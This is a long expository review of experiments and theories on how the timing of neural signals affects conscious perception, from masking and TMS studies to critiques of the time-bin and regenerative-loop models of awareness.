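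Nothing appeared on a screen, so the V1 pulse could not have blocked a first sweep of signals from the eyes. It most likely disrupted signals returning from V5, and the interval is about right for such a short path. However, the coil also stimulates neighbouring areas such as V2, and an artificial spot of light may depend on V1 in ways that normal vision does not. Tapia and Beck mention two patients with damage to the visual pathway who saw spots of light in their blind field when researchers stimulated the parietal cortex, so some visual sensations may not need an intact V1.

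Later experiments used real images. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* describes one in which pulses disrupted awareness of motion first when delivered over early visual cortex, later over V5, and later still over early visual cortex again. This order would be expected if a signal travelled up to V5 and back. Tapia and Beck describe a similar pattern for pictures of animals. Pulses over early visual cortex at 90–210 ms made the pictures harder to see and slower to categorise. Pulses over the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects, did so only at 150 ms.

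Top-down signals can also take effect before a stimulus appears. When two spots flash alternately, people see one spot moving back and forth. They detect a target on its path more easily if it appears where and when the motion predicts. *TMS Over V5 Disrupts Motion Prediction* reports that TMS pulses over V5 removed this advantage when they came 53–13 ms before the target. This supports the suggestion that context can already be in place when sensory input arrives.

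### First sweep or feedback

It is now less clear that a TMS pulse at about 100 ms interrupts only top-down signals. An unseen masked target can still speed up people's responses to a mask that resembles it. This effect, called priming, probably depends on the first sweep, which the mask leaves intact. If TMS blocked only top-down signals, a target hidden by TMS should also produce priming. In the four experiments that Tapia and Beck review, which used pulses at 60–100 ms, priming was weaker in two and absent in the other two. The pulses therefore seem to have disrupted the first sweep as well.

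A direct comparison of masks and TMS pulses, using the same targets and participants, supports the same conclusion. The most effective mask came 33 ms after the target, and the most effective pulse came 75 ms after it. If the target's signal takes 60 ms to reach the cortex, that pulse came only 15 ms after the signal arrived, which leaves little time for signals to travel to higher areas and back. But TMS can disturb the cortex for longer than the pulse lasts, so an early pulse could still affect later signals.

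When a mask has hidden a target, a pulse about 100 ms after the mask can hide the mask and make the target visible again. The first sweep from the target must therefore have survived the mask, and the mask must have prevented some later step. Together, these results suggest that the later period matters for seeing, but a single pulse at 100 ms cannot show this.

### What the first spikes can support

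The arrival time of top-down signals would not matter if people could see using only the first sweep. In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people photographs for 20 ms and asked them to respond when a photograph contained an animal. The participants were right about 94% of the time, and their EEG responses to pictures with and without animals diverged about 150 ms after the picture appeared. If the signal had passed through ten stages by then, each stage had about 15 ms. A neuron firing 100 times a second produces one or two spikes in that time.

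Such brief activity can carry enough information to identify an object's category. In 2005 Chou Hung, Gabriel Kreiman, Tomaso Poggio and James DiCarlo recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys and used a computer program to identify the category from the cells' activity. Activity from about 100 neurons, in windows as short as 12.5 ms, was enough. The program received each cell's activity as a separate input, so the results are compatible with a place code in which each cell fires once or not at all, and do not require a code based on latency.

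Those who think seeing requires top-down signals reply that discriminating a stimulus differs from being aware of it. Blindsight is one piece of evidence for this. Tapia and Beck cite another, the direct comparison of masking and TMS, in which both methods made people rate the target as less visible without making them worse at choosing which of two places it had appeared in. *Decoupling of early V5 motion processing from visual awareness* (2020) adds an example with moving stimuli. Researchers applied TMS pulses to V5 at six delays and measured how accurately people judged the motion and how aware of it they were. Pulses interfered with judgements of fast motion as early as 53 ms. Accuracy and awareness fell together for slow motion, but for fast motion accuracy fell without a matching loss of awareness.

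The reply is sound but limited. People in the animal experiment could see many of the pictures, so their accuracy does not show when they became aware of them. Tapia and Beck add that short presentations do not rule out fast two-way signalling, since the masks in such experiments may have worked poorly. But if accuracy cannot establish awareness, both sides have to rely on visibility ratings, which a pulse or mask could lower by making people more cautious.

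### Cues that come after the stimulus

Theories differ on how late a stimulus can become conscious. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* contrasts two kinds. In the first, sensory areas determine within 100–150 ms whether a stimulus becomes conscious. The second requires wider broadcasting, and only this kind readily allows a missed stimulus to become conscious because something later draws attention to its trace.

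Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, using a faint striped patch that appeared for 50 ms. They set its contrast so that, without a cue, people could report the direction of its stripes on about 80% of trials. After the patch had gone, a 50 ms cue drew attention either to its location or to a different one. Cues at the patch's location 100–400 ms after the patch helped people detect it and judge the direction of its stripes, and raised their ratings of its visibility. An independent group has replicated the effect.

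Perhaps people had seen the patch and the cue only kept them from forgetting it. Cues after a display help people to remember it, as in Sperling's letter experiment. *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli* therefore asked people to reproduce the orientation of the patch and separated two ways in which a cue could help. The probability of an error of e degrees is

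p(e) = (1 − g) f(e) + g/180

Here g is the proportion of trials on which the person guesses, so that every error is equally likely, and f is a bell-shaped curve whose width reflects the precision of responses on the other trials. Cues reduced g but had little effect on the width, so they made people more likely to know the orientation at all without making that knowledge much more precise.

This fits the idea that the cue triggers conscious access, but forgetting could produce the same pattern, since a person who saw the patch and then completely forgot it would also guess. *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* (Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence against a pure memory effect. The cue's benefit grew as the target became harder to see, and it appeared even when the task did not require people to hold a particular location in memory until they were prompted.

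In *Retrospective attention strengthens a report-independent neural signature of visual perception* (2024), cues at the target's location strengthened its late EEG signature but not the early response, even when participants did not have to report the target. A program trained on the trials without a report could also predict how visible people found the target in trials with one. The cue therefore seems to affect more than the report, although a silent memory of the target could leave a similar trace.

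Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, showed people masked words and then played a spoken word that was either related in meaning or not. The written word appeared for 12–48 ms, and the spoken one followed about 200 ms after it had gone (preLights, *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, 2026). After a related word, people were better at detecting that there had been a written word and at saying what it was, but no better at saying whether it was in capitals or where it had been on the screen. A related word played before the written one did help them report the case of the letters.

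A related word could help people guess the written word, so the researchers controlled for guessing by including trials without a written word and many different word pairs. If guessing doesn't explain the result, a top-down signal can bring the meaning of a word to awareness after the details of its appearance are lost. People then have conscious access to the word, though whether they have seen it is debatable. The result is hard to explain if access requires a top-down signal to coincide with sensory input in early visual cortex.

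The delays in these experiments are also far too long for coincidence detection in a single cell. If a cell's voltage fades with a time constant of 20 ms, the effect of an input shrinks to e^(−20), or about two billionths, of its original size after 400 ms. Something else must preserve the trace until the cue arrives, such as activity circulating in a loop or a brief change in the strength of synapses. If the trace lasts that long, the cue doesn't need to arrive at a precise moment.

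### The phase of the alpha rhythm

Alpha waves in the brain just before a stimulus appears may affect whether people see it. These waves have a rhythm of 8–12 cycles per second and are strongest at the back of the head. In 2009 Kyle Mathewson and others found that people were more likely to see a masked target if it appeared at one phase of the cycle than at the opposite phase, provided the rhythm was strong. The same year Niko Busch, Julien Dubois and Rufin VanRullen reported that the phase of a slightly slower rhythm, about 7 cycles per second, accounted for at least 16% of the variation in whether people detected a faint flash.

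Tapia and Beck suggest how alpha phase could interact with masking. Half a cycle at 10 Hz lasts 50 ms, which is also about the interval between target and mask at which masking works best. If the target arrives when the rhythm is suppressing the cortex, the mask will arrive when the cortex is most responsive. This cannot fully explain masking, because masking also occurs, though less often, when alpha is weak and its phase has little effect.

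Other researchers have failed to find the phase effect. Christopher Benwell and others (2017) asked people to judge the brightness of barely visible stimuli and to rate their awareness of them. Phase before the stimulus predicted neither accuracy nor awareness at any frequency. When the rhythm was weak, people gave higher awareness ratings but were no more accurate. In 2019 Manuela Ruzzoli and others tried to reproduce the effect of alpha phase on detection and failed. Researchers can test many frequencies, electrodes and moments, which makes it easy to find a phase effect by chance. The effect may be real under some conditions, but it is a weak basis for a theory. Even a reliable effect would concern how responsive the cortex is when a signal arrives, which is a condition for seeing.

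### Libet's half second

The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet made the best-known claim about how long awareness takes. In the 1960s he stimulated the touch cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. At the weakest current that worked, patients felt something only if the pulses continued for about half a second. Libet concluded that any conscious sensation, including one from a touch on the skin, requires about half a second of suitable brain activity.

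People do not seem to feel touches half a second late. Libet proposed that the brain assigns the sensation to the time of the first cortical response, which occurs within tens of milliseconds. In 1979 he and others tested this by pairing a train of pulses to the cortex with a single pulse to the skin. When the skin pulse came 200 ms after the train began, patients still tended to feel the skin pulse first. He also found that a train of cortical pulses starting a few hundred milliseconds after a touch could stop patients from reporting the touch, as a mask does in vision.

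Patricia Churchland, Gilberto Gomes, Susan Pockett and others disputed these conclusions. Weak electrical pulses are an unnatural input, and the half second may be the time they need to build up an effective response in the cortex. A tap on the skin may produce such a response at once. Stronger cortical pulses needed less time, which fits this explanation. Pockett reanalysed Libet's data in 2002 and argued that they were compatible with sensations taking about 80 ms, so the brain would not need to date sensations back. The masking result shows that later activity can affect what people report, but that activity might erase a memory of the touch rather than prevent the feeling. Half a second is therefore at most an upper limit for some stimuli.

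### When people think they noticed

Recent experiments try to measure the time of conscious access by giving people two tasks in quick succession. When the tasks overlap, people respond late to the second stimulus, an effect called the psychological refractory period. In an experiment by Mariano Sigman and Dehaene, people compared numbers and then judged the pitch of a tone. The early brain response to the tone came on time, but the later positive wave, the P3, was delayed when the tasks overlapped. Workspace theorists infer that the brain held the tone in an unconscious buffer until the workspace was free.

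If so, people should not notice the wait. In *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, participants made four timing estimates after each trial. According to Dehaene, they judged that a letter shown during the first task had appeared at or after the end of that task, and they did not notice that their response to it was slow.

Lepauvre (2025), in *Temporal Crossroads*, used the method with the pictures and durations from the 2025 test of workspace theory and integrated information theory. Twenty-one people looked for rare targets, as in that test, and also judged whether a tone was high or low. The tone came 0, 116, 232 or 466 ms after the picture either appeared or disappeared. Even when the picture was irrelevant and required no response, people judged the tone about 110 ms more slowly when it came as the picture appeared than when it came 466 ms later. This delay did not depend on how long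 the picture stayed up. Lepauvre had predicted no delay when the picture disappeared, but there was a small one, which reached 40 ms for the longest pictures.

Eleven of the participants returned for a second experiment and estimated how long each decision had taken. Lepauvre excluded one who did poorly on the tones. When a non-target picture and the tone came together, responses to the tone were 0.14–0.15 seconds slower, but people's estimates rose by only 0.03–0.04 seconds. They missed most of the delay, whereas Lepauvre had predicted they would miss all of it.

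Lepauvre takes the results as evidence that conscious access to a picture is brief even when the picture stays on the screen. This would help workspace theory explain why the prefrontal cortex carried information about pictures for only a fraction of a second in the 2025 test. In a reanalysis of that test, parts of the prefrontal cortex carried the information for longer when the pictures were relevant to the task. The delay in the dual-task experiment was also longer when the pictures were relevant.

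The inference depends on treating the delay as a delay in awareness. People may hear a tone at once but have to wait before deciding on its pitch. They may also be poor at timing their own responses while doing two tasks. Lepauvre notes that people seem to be more aware of the delay when the picture comes first than when the sound does, which a general bottleneck in consciousness does not predict. He also accepts that the experience of the picture could outlast the brief period of access, and that his experiments cannot test this.

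### Trigger and content

Masking, paired magnetic pulses and late cues all indicate that events after the first response to a stimulus can determine whether a person consciously accesses it. Timing therefore has a trigger role in a broad sense, since the same event helps, hinders or does nothing depending on when it occurs. But the effective delays range from 5–45 ms between pulses to V5 and V1 to 400 ms for a cue, so they do not point to a single coincidence window. The experiments also do not meet the strict causal test, which requires the number of spikes to stay the same. A mask adds input, a magnetic pulse disrupts many cells at once, and a cue probably strengthens some responses.

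There is less evidence that timing determines the content of what people see. A late cue can bring back a faint patch of stripes, but the direction of the stripes comes from the patch, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the brain represents that direction by when cells fire. The illusion that pairs one shape with the stripes of another comes closest, because timing there affects what people see. But it only affects which shape goes with which stripes, as in binding by synchrony, and the shape and the stripes can each still depend on which cells are active.

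## A purely temporal access code

In every mechanism covered so far, what a person perceives depends on which cells are active, even when the timing of signals affects whether they perceive it. Dresp-Langley and Durup's time-bin model removes this dependence on which cells are active. The model draws on an earlier theory of short-term memory and an earlier proposal that certain firing patterns are innately linked to experiences.

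### Memories in the cycles of a rhythm

*Storage of 7 ± 2 Short-Term Memories in Oscillatory Subcycles* (Lisman and Idiart, 1995) proposes an explanation of how people can hold about seven items in mind. In the model, each cycle of a slow brain rhythm (5–12 Hz) contains several faster cycles at about 40 Hz, and each fast cycle holds one item. A slow cycle at 6 Hz lasts 167 ms and a fast cycle lasts 25 ms, so between six and seven fast cycles fit in a slow one. The sequence repeats on every slow cycle, which keeps the items in memory. The model also accounts for the speed at which people search their memory. They take about 38 ms longer to say whether something was on a list for each additional item on the list. Lisman developed the model further with Ole Jensen.

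Dresp-Langley (2017), in *A temporal access code to consciousness?*, interprets this as a theory of conscious states in which a critical firing pattern can trigger such a state anywhere in the brain, whatever the function of the cells that fire.

Lisman and Idiart's original model, which concerns short-term memory, doesn't support that reading. *Serial representation of items during working memory maintenance at letter-selective cortical sites* (Bahramisharif, Jensen and colleagues, 2018), which Lisman co-wrote, states that the spatial pattern of activity within a fast cycle represents the item. The item therefore has a place code, and timing gives only its position in the list. Lisman and Idiart also attributed the repetition to changes in the cells' excitability, whereas the time-bin model centers on activity circulating in loops.

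Bahramisharif and colleagues tested the memory model with electrodes on the brains of 15 patients, who memorised three letters at a time. Only 14 of 1,315 recording sites responded differently to different letters. While the patients held the letters in mind, fast activity at these sites peaked at successively later phases of a 7–13 Hz rhythm for the first, second and third letters.

A later study of single neurons gave only partly matching results. Liebe, Niediek and colleagues (2025), in *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory*, recorded 1,420 neurons in the medial temporal lobes of 16 patients who memorised the order of four pictures. During the delay before the answer, a picture's position in the sequence could be read from the phase of firing but not from firing rates, so this result passes the information test. However, the order in which the cells fired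 did not match the order of the pictures.

Liebe and colleagues suggest that the phases depend on the frequency of the rhythm and on the interval between pictures, which was 400 ms. Suppose, for simplicity, that the cells for each picture keep firing at the phase at which it appeared. At 3 Hz, a cycle lasts 333 ms, so each picture falls 67 ms later in the cycle than the one before, and the cells fire in the right order. At 2 Hz, a cycle lasts 500 ms, so each picture falls 100 ms earlier in the cycle than the one before, and the cells fire in the order first, fourth, third, second. In The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the neuroscientist Ueli Rutishauser, who reviewed the paper, says that order memory needs a new model.

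Both experiments used letters or pictures that the patients could see. They are relevant to how people remember a sequence, but neither tests whether timing determines what becomes conscious.

### Helekar's experience-coding patterns

In *On the Possibility of Universal Neural Coding of Subjective Experience* (1999), S. A. Helekar asked why some neural activity comes with experience and some does not. He proposed that a special set of firing patterns has an elementary, nonarbitrary link to particular experiences. Dresp-Langley compares this to the genetic code, in which each three-letter sequence has a fixed link to an amino acid. Any pattern in Helekar's set would produce an experience whenever it was repeated, and no other pattern would.

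Helekar based his calculations on states lasting 30 ms, divided into 3 ms bins. Each state has ten bins and 1,024 possible patterns, of which only some would produce experiences. His main prediction was that the neural correlates of consciousness are essentially innate and universal, so the same pattern should accompany the same experience in everyone. He allowed the patterns to be "temporal or spatiotemporal", so he did not commit to a purely temporal code.

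Dresp-Langley and Durup object that an innate link between the patterns and conscious experience conflicts with the evidence that experience reshapes the brain. This is only partly fair, because Helekar's proposal required only that link to be innate. Helekar thought that the circuits producing the patterns emerge during evolution and development, partly through connections that change with use.

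Their stronger objection is that the brain can represent the same content with or without consciousness, as when a masked word that people cannot see still affects their responses. The pattern that represents a content therefore cannot be what makes it conscious, unless something else about the pattern differs when the person becomes aware of the content.

### The four postulates

Dresp-Langley and Durup base the time-bin model on four postulates:

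1. Only nonconscious processes have enough capacity to handle the mixture of spatial and temporal signals coming from many sensory areas at once.
2. The temporal signatures of conscious states arise and become stable in circuits that reverberate over long distances, beyond the areas that have specific functions.
3. A signature produces a conscious state only when activity patterns that represent memories coincide in time to a statistically significant degree.
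4. The signature is independent of the content of signals and of the brain's spatial maps.

The model concerns the conscious state and not its contents. If someone feels tired, for example, one set of signals represents the tiredness and a separate mechanism makes the feeling conscious.

The claim that circuits reverberate over long distances comes from workspace theory, and the idea that memories match current signals comes from Grossberg's resonance theory. Dresp-Langley and Durup add that reverberation separates the temporal part of a message from the spatial part. They suggest decorrelation as a possible mechanism, which makes signals in different channels less alike and so reduces interference between them.

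The model needs to remove information about where the signals came from, and decorrelating the channels does not do that. Two neurons can fire in completely unrelated patterns while an observer can still tell which neuron produced which spikes and what each represents. Later, in *Artificial Consciousness*, Dresp-Langley (2023) suggested that the separation may depend on an unknown critical internal threshold.

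### A loop of three neurons

Dresp-Langley and Durup picture the circuit as a closed polygon with a neuron at each corner. Each side is a path that delays a signal by a multiple of 6 ms. They chose 6 ms as an estimate of how precisely neurons can time their signals, based on the variability of synaptic transmission and the brief period after a spike when a neuron cannot fire again. Estimates of this precision range from 3 to 10 ms.

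They do not work through a numerical example, but a small one shows how a loop produces a pattern. Suppose that signals take 6 ms to travel from neuron A to neuron B, 12 ms from B to C, and 18 ms from C back to A. If A fires at 0 ms, B fires at 6 ms, C fires at 18 ms and A fires again at 36 ms. Dividing the time into 6 ms bins, and writing 1 for a bin with a spike from any of the three neurons and 0 for a bin without one, gives

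110100

and the pattern repeats every 36 ms. No single neuron produces it, since each fires only once per cycle. The pattern exists only in their combined output.

In the model, the loop forms through learning. When a neuron becomes active, it sends signals along all its paths. Any neuron that receives one at the same time as the next input stays active. If inputs arrive at 0, 6, 18 and 36 ms, the signal from A reaches B together with the second input, the signal from B reaches C together with the third, and the signal from C reaches A together with the fourth. The connections that carried these signals grow stronger. Signals on paths that are too long arrive too late and die out. Once all three connections are strong enough, the loop can keep the pattern going.

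Dresp-Langley and Durup think that development determines which patterns last. In their view, a newborn's patterns and their early links to conscious states are more or less arbitrary, but a link becomes stable if its pattern keeps recurring. This process, which they call developmental selection, replaces Helekar's innate link. They also suggest that experience becomes conscious only at the age of two or three, but they cite no evidence for this.

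Developmental selection can explain why some patterns become common but not why a common pattern should be conscious. Practice often makes an action less conscious, as when a driver no longer needs to think about changing gear. If repetition strengthens the code for conscious access, something else must explain why many well-practised actions need so little conscious access.

Dresp-Langley (2017) illustrates the last step, the threshold, with the simple task of responding to a signal, which people can do with or without awareness. In both cases, specialised areas exchange the messages needed to turn sensation into movement. The task becomes conscious only if the signals reverberating in the dedicated circuits coincide often enough to push the strength of the connections past a statistical threshold. If several patterns compete, only the strongest becomes conscious, which is meant to explain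 why people seem to be conscious of one thing at a time.

### The capacity estimate

Dresp-Langley and Durup assume that a conscious state lasts about 300 ms. At 6 ms per bin, that gives

300 / 6 = 50 bins,

and they assign one bit to each, so a conscious state can contain 50 bits. This corresponds to about 10¹⁵ different patterns, which seems more than enough to give every conscious state its own.

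Fifty bits is the maximum, however, and it requires that a spike be as likely as no spike and that the bins be independent. If the chance of a spike is 10% per bin, or about 17 spikes per second, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits per bin and 23 bits in total, which still allows about 11 million patterns. The maximum also depends on bin width, falling to 30 bits with 10 ms bins and doubling to 100 with 3 ms bins.

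Noise reduces the capacity further. Dresp-Langley and Durup say that the code need not be perfectly accurate, only robust against major errors. If the brain has to recognise a pattern even when any one of its 50 bins is wrong, it must treat that pattern and the 50 others that differ from it in one bin as the same message. That limits the capacity to about 44 bits, even when spikes and silences are equally common.

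Repetition matters much more. The three-neuron loop goes through its cycle about eight times in 300 ms, but the first 36 ms determine the rest, so its pattern can carry at most 6 bits, however long it continues. To use all 50 bins, a loop would need a cycle of 300 ms, and the conscious state would end before reverberation could sustain the pattern. A loop that runs through its pattern just twice can carry at most 25 bits. The model needs repetition for resonance, but repetition reduces capacity, so it can't have as much of both as it needs.

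In 2017, Dresp-Langley gave a second figure of 61 bits, for the case in which spikes and silences are equally likely, and she repeated it in 2023. This is impossible, because 50 bins with two options each can hold at most 50 bits. The mistake probably comes from a common approximation for neurons that fire rarely, in which a bin with spike probability p provides p log₂(e/p) bits. At a probability of 0.1, this gives 23.8 bits for the 50 bins, close to the correct 23.4. At 0.5, which is too high for the approximation to work, it gives 61 bits.

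Dresp-Langley compares her figures with an estimate that people store roughly 130,000 to 8 million visual prototypes, which would take 17–23 bits to label. The 23 bits available at a realistic firing rate would be just enough to label them all if there were no noise and no repetition. A pattern that repeated once at the same firing rate could carry about 12 bits, enough for only a few thousand labels.

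None of these figures is evidence for timing over location, because fifty neurons that each fire or stay silent in a single 6 ms bin can also carry 50 bits, in a fiftieth of the time.

### The reader and the starting point

A pattern can act as a code only if something in the brain responds to it differently from other patterns. Dresp-Langley and Durup do not say which neurons would respond to their bar code in this way.

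Their mechanism suggests that each loop may be its own reader. A loop keeps going only when the intervals between its inputs match its delays, so it responds to one pattern but not to most others. But then access depends on a particular set of neurons with particular connections, and the pattern only activates them. It also remains unclear how the loop would make a content available for speech, reasoning and action.

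A separate reader would have to receive spikes from all three neurons, and the pattern it received would depend on where it was. If spikes from B took 6 ms longer to arrive than spikes from A and C, the reader would receive 101100, which is the original cycle in reverse.

The reader would also have to ignore neurons outside the loop. Dresp-Langley's 2017 paper describes a hypothetical network of 10,000 principal neurons. If each fired just once a second, about 60 spikes would occur in every 6 ms bin, so every bin would contain a 1 and the pattern would disappear. To recover it, the reader would have to pick out the loop's spikes, which requires knowing which neurons fired them.

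Even a reader connected to the right neurons needs a starting point for the pattern. It could read the cycle 110100 as any of six sequences, including 101001 and 010011, depending on the bin where it started. Dresp-Langley and Durup propose measuring the intervals starting from the first spike. This works if the circuit was silent beforehand, but neurons are rarely silent, and a loop that is already running has no first spike. A reader could avoid the problem by treating sequences that differ only in their starting point as the same pattern, but that would reduce the number of different six-bin messages from 64 to 14.

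Lisman and Idiart's model has a better solution. According to *On cross-frequency phase-phase coupling between theta and gamma oscillations in the hippocampus*, the slow rhythm in such models can mark the start and end of the sequence for the network reading the items. The same paper found that fast cycles in the hippocampus drift relative to the slow rhythm instead of starting at fixed phases, so even this marker may not allow precise timing within the sequence. Dresp-Langley and Durup's model makes no predictions about particular frequencies, so it is more general but lacks such a marker.

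### Trigger or label

Dresp-Langley and Durup describe the signature as independent of content, so it would seem to act only as a trigger. A trigger needs only one bit, for on or off, so there would be no reason to calculate how many different patterns the brain could produce.

They also seem to give the patterns a larger role, saying that each unique conscious state should have its own temporal pattern. In 2017, Dresp-Langley described each stored representation as having its own temporal "tag", which produces a conscious state when the brain retrieves it. One of her examples is a purple giraffe with wings. The brain has too few neurons to reserve some for every possible combination of features, so it would store the winged giraffe as a whole and give it a tag.

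A tag would identify a content without describing it, as a library shelf mark identifies a book. This is the most useful version of the model because it explains why the brain would need so many patterns. But the tag would be useless unless something connected it to the cells that represent purple, giraffes and wings, and those connections would make conscious access depend on location again.

The tag version also conflicts with Dresp-Langley and Durup's explanation of déjà vu. They say that identical signatures do not necessarily produce identical experiences, and that states with different signatures can both feel familiar. They answer that the code is statistical and gives only the brain's best guess. That could explain occasional mistakes, such as a new place seeming familiar. But if the same pattern regularly accompanied different experiences, it could not identify any of them.

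They could reply that each pattern is unique to a state, and that one state can have various contents. But if content is excluded, it is hard to see what distinguishes one conscious state from another except the pattern itself. The claim that each pattern is unique to a state would then be true by definition and would explain nothing.

Development adds to the problem. Dresp-Langley and Durup think that learning reduces the number of stable patterns while a person's conscious experiences become more varied, but a shrinking set of patterns can't uniquely label a growing set of experiences. They attribute a seemingly new experience to a pattern that combines memories in a new way and crosses the threshold for the first time. Repetition could not yet have made that pattern stable, so stability can't be a requirement for access.

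### Coincidence without synchrony

Dresp-Langley and Durup do not specify the statistical threshold. It might be, for example, three standard deviations above the average number of neurons that fire together. In a circuit of 1,000 neurons, each with a 10% chance of firing in any bin, that average is 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A bin in which 130 fire would therefore be a significant coincidence.

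However, this example amounts to a test for synchrony, because it detects unusually many neurons firing at the same moment. Dresp-Langley's 2017 paper says that the code does not need firing synchrony, but the 2009 paper says that it relies on the simultaneous activation of sets of cells above a threshold.

The two statements are compatible if the coincidence occurs where signals arrive. In the three-neuron loop, no two neurons ever fire together, but each signal reaches its target at the same moment as another input. The model would then need signals to arrive together within the dedicated circuits, but would not need sensory areas to share a rhythm. This claim is narrower than it first appears, because most theories that rely on coincidence detection allow signals to leave their sources at different times.

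The threshold also undermines the claim that the pattern alone is enough. Dresp-Langley and Durup say that whether a pattern triggers a conscious state depends on the strength of the connections among the neurons that produce it. The pattern 110100 could therefore trigger a conscious state when a strongly connected loop produces it but not when a weakly connected one does. Connection strength is a property of particular cells, whereas a bar code works the same way wherever it is printed.

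### What could refute the model

Neither the 2009 paper nor its later restatements report a recording or simulation that tests the model. In 2017, Dresp-Langley wrote that simulations of her network of 10,000 neurons, each connected to five others, "would show" that it can sustain patterns up to 50 bins long, but she did not report any. The claim is plausible because a random network of that kind would contain many long loops. The expected number of loops with k neurons is roughly 5ᵏ/k, which gives about 42 loops of three neurons and nearly a million loops of ten. A simulation would still have to show that one loop's pattern survives when its neurons also belong to many other loops.

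Dresp-Langley and Durup acknowledge that nobody has described resonators in the brain that receive, amplify and transmit messages patterned in time. They defend the model as a deliberate simplification, meant to show how a brain could generate conscious states using few resources. That is a reasonable aim for a first proposal, but it leaves open whether any brain works this way.

By 2023, Dresp-Langley was more cautious. She wrote that temporal signatures "could provide the keys" to consciousness, but that nobody has found the reliable, unifying tags that would give stable access over time. She repeated the four postulates in a slightly weaker form and added a fifth point, that how the brain generates conscious states does not explain the ability to imagine possible futures. She had already made the same criticism of Lisman, Idiart and Jensen's model.

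Failing to find the pattern would not refute the model. Any suitable neurons could produce it, so it might always be in cells the experimenter did not record. A fair test would apply the causal test to neurons that a person or animal is using to detect a stimulus.

Suppose researchers could replay the activity recorded when an animal detected a faint touch, first unchanged and then with each spike moved at random by up to 20 ms. These shifts would scramble any pattern made of 6 ms bins. If the animal detected the touch as often in both replays, and the researchers confirmed that the scrambled timing persisted throughout the circuits involved, a precise temporal pattern could not be necessary for access.

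Testing the claim that location does not matter requires a different experiment, in which researchers would play the original pattern, with the same number of spikes, into another group of neurons with equally strong long-distance connections. The model predicts that the animal will enter the same conscious state. If the pattern produces that state only when played into the original neurons, the code is not purely temporal.

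Dresp-Langley and Durup think that only some neurons can take part, so they could object that the second group had not been primed during development. To test this, they would have to say in advance which neurons are suitable and how to recognise them without checking whether they produce consciousness.

There is also disagreement about whether an animal experiment would count. In 2009, Dresp-Langley and Durup thought other species could have equivalent conscious states with their own temporal signatures. In 2023, Dresp-Langley argued that only humans are conscious and that other animals are only aware of their surroundings. On the later view, the decisive experiment would have to control the timing of individual spikes in people, which researchers cannot yet do on the scale the model requires.

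## Spike patterns regenerated in recurrent circuits

In the time-bin model, consciousness depends on a temporal pattern, but the model does not connect that pattern to what the person is conscious of. In *Organizational closure through regenerative signaling as a possible basis for conscious awareness*, Cariani and Baker (2026) treat temporal patterns as the contents of consciousness. They propose that a person is aware only while circuits in the brain keep regenerating their own signals.

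### Signals that reproduce themselves

Cariani and Baker apply an idea from theoretical biology to neural signals. A living cell stays alive by continually rebuilding the molecules it consists of, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. In Cariani and Baker's account, a signal travels round a loop, for example from the thalamus to the cortex and back, and returns in a form that starts the same signal again. After one complete trip, the process can sustain itself. They compare the ignition of workspace theory to starting an engine, and they attribute awareness to the sustained regeneration that follows, like the running of the engine.

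They propose two general hypotheses. The regeneration hypothesis is that awareness requires loops that sustain their signals in this way. The structure hypothesis is that a loop can regenerate a signal only if the signal keeps its form, so scrambling the form may abolish awareness. Neither hypothesis specifies the form, which could be a profile of firing rates across many cells (a combined rate and place code) or a pattern of spikes in time. Only in their more specific time-domain theory is it the temporal pattern. Evidence that awareness needs recurrent loops therefore supports the regeneration hypothesis but not necessarily the time-domain theory.

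In the time-domain theory, timing has both a trigger role and a content role, because a content is conscious while recurrent loops regenerate its spike pattern, and that pattern specifies what the content is. Unlike the time-bin signature, the pattern does not have to be attached to a content, because it already encodes one, such as the pitch of a voice.

Cariani and Baker state the regeneration hypothesis as a necessary condition for awareness, but elsewhere they call sustained regeneration both necessary and sufficient. They also think awareness is all or nothing, and that holding a single distinction is enough for it.

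Their theory also covers more than conscious access. They think that in an awake person, local loops within one sense and global loops across the brain form a single network, and that the signals in both are contents of awareness. In their theory, unlike in workspace theory, fine visual detail can therefore be conscious before it enters the global loops. Conscious access would presumably correspond to the signals in the global loops, which connect the senses with memory, speech and action.

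### How a delay loop keeps a pattern

A circuit could pick out a repeating temporal pattern by comparing new spikes with delayed copies of earlier ones. Suppose a neuron fires two spikes 4 ms apart and repeats the pair every 12 ms, at 0, 4, 12, 16, 24 and 28 ms. It also fires one stray spike at 19 ms. A copy of every spike travels along a path that takes 12 ms, so the copies arrive at 12, 16, 24, 28, 31, 36 and 40 ms. A coincidence detector at the end of the path fires only when a new spike and a delayed copy arrive together, which happens at 12, 16, 24 and 28 ms. The detector does not respond to the stray spike, because no copy arrives at 19 ms and no new spike arrives at 31 ms.

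The detector would pass nothing with a 10 ms path, and only the second spike of each pair with a 4 ms path. *Time Is of the Essence* (Cariani and Baker, 2022) describes neural timing nets, which are arrays of such detectors with many different delays. The nets' outputs are also spike patterns, so the information can stay in the timing of spikes from one stage to the next.

The strict rule filters a pattern but can't store it. If the neuron stops firing after 28 ms, the last delayed copies arrive with no new spikes to match them, and the circuit stops firing. To keep the pattern going, the loop has to pass delayed spikes even when no new spike arrives with them, but then the stray spike circulates too.

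Cariani and Baker (2026), in *Temporal codes and recurrent timing nets for rhythmic expectancy*, use a less strict rule to model how people pick up musical rhythms. Every loop carries the input, and the network gives more weight to loops whose last two cycles are more strongly correlated. Identical cycles have a correlation of 1. In the example, using 1 ms steps, the 12 ms loop has a correlation of 0.77 after two cycles, despite the stray spike, and the 10 ms loop has a correlation of −0.25. The network then predicts the next event mainly from the loops that have matched best. When a rhythm changes, the network adapts within about two repetitions.

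However, this model doesn't regenerate anything. The signal in each loop is just the input from one delay earlier, so a rhythm disappears from a loop one cycle after the sound stops. Cariani and Baker call it a "toy" model and say that they have yet to work out realistic biophysics for it.

In Cariani and Baker's theory, awareness requires a neural loop that sustains its own activity. A signal dies out if each trip around the loop weakens it and builds up if each trip strengthens it slightly. They suggest that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, switch the loops relevant to a task from weakening signals to strengthening them.

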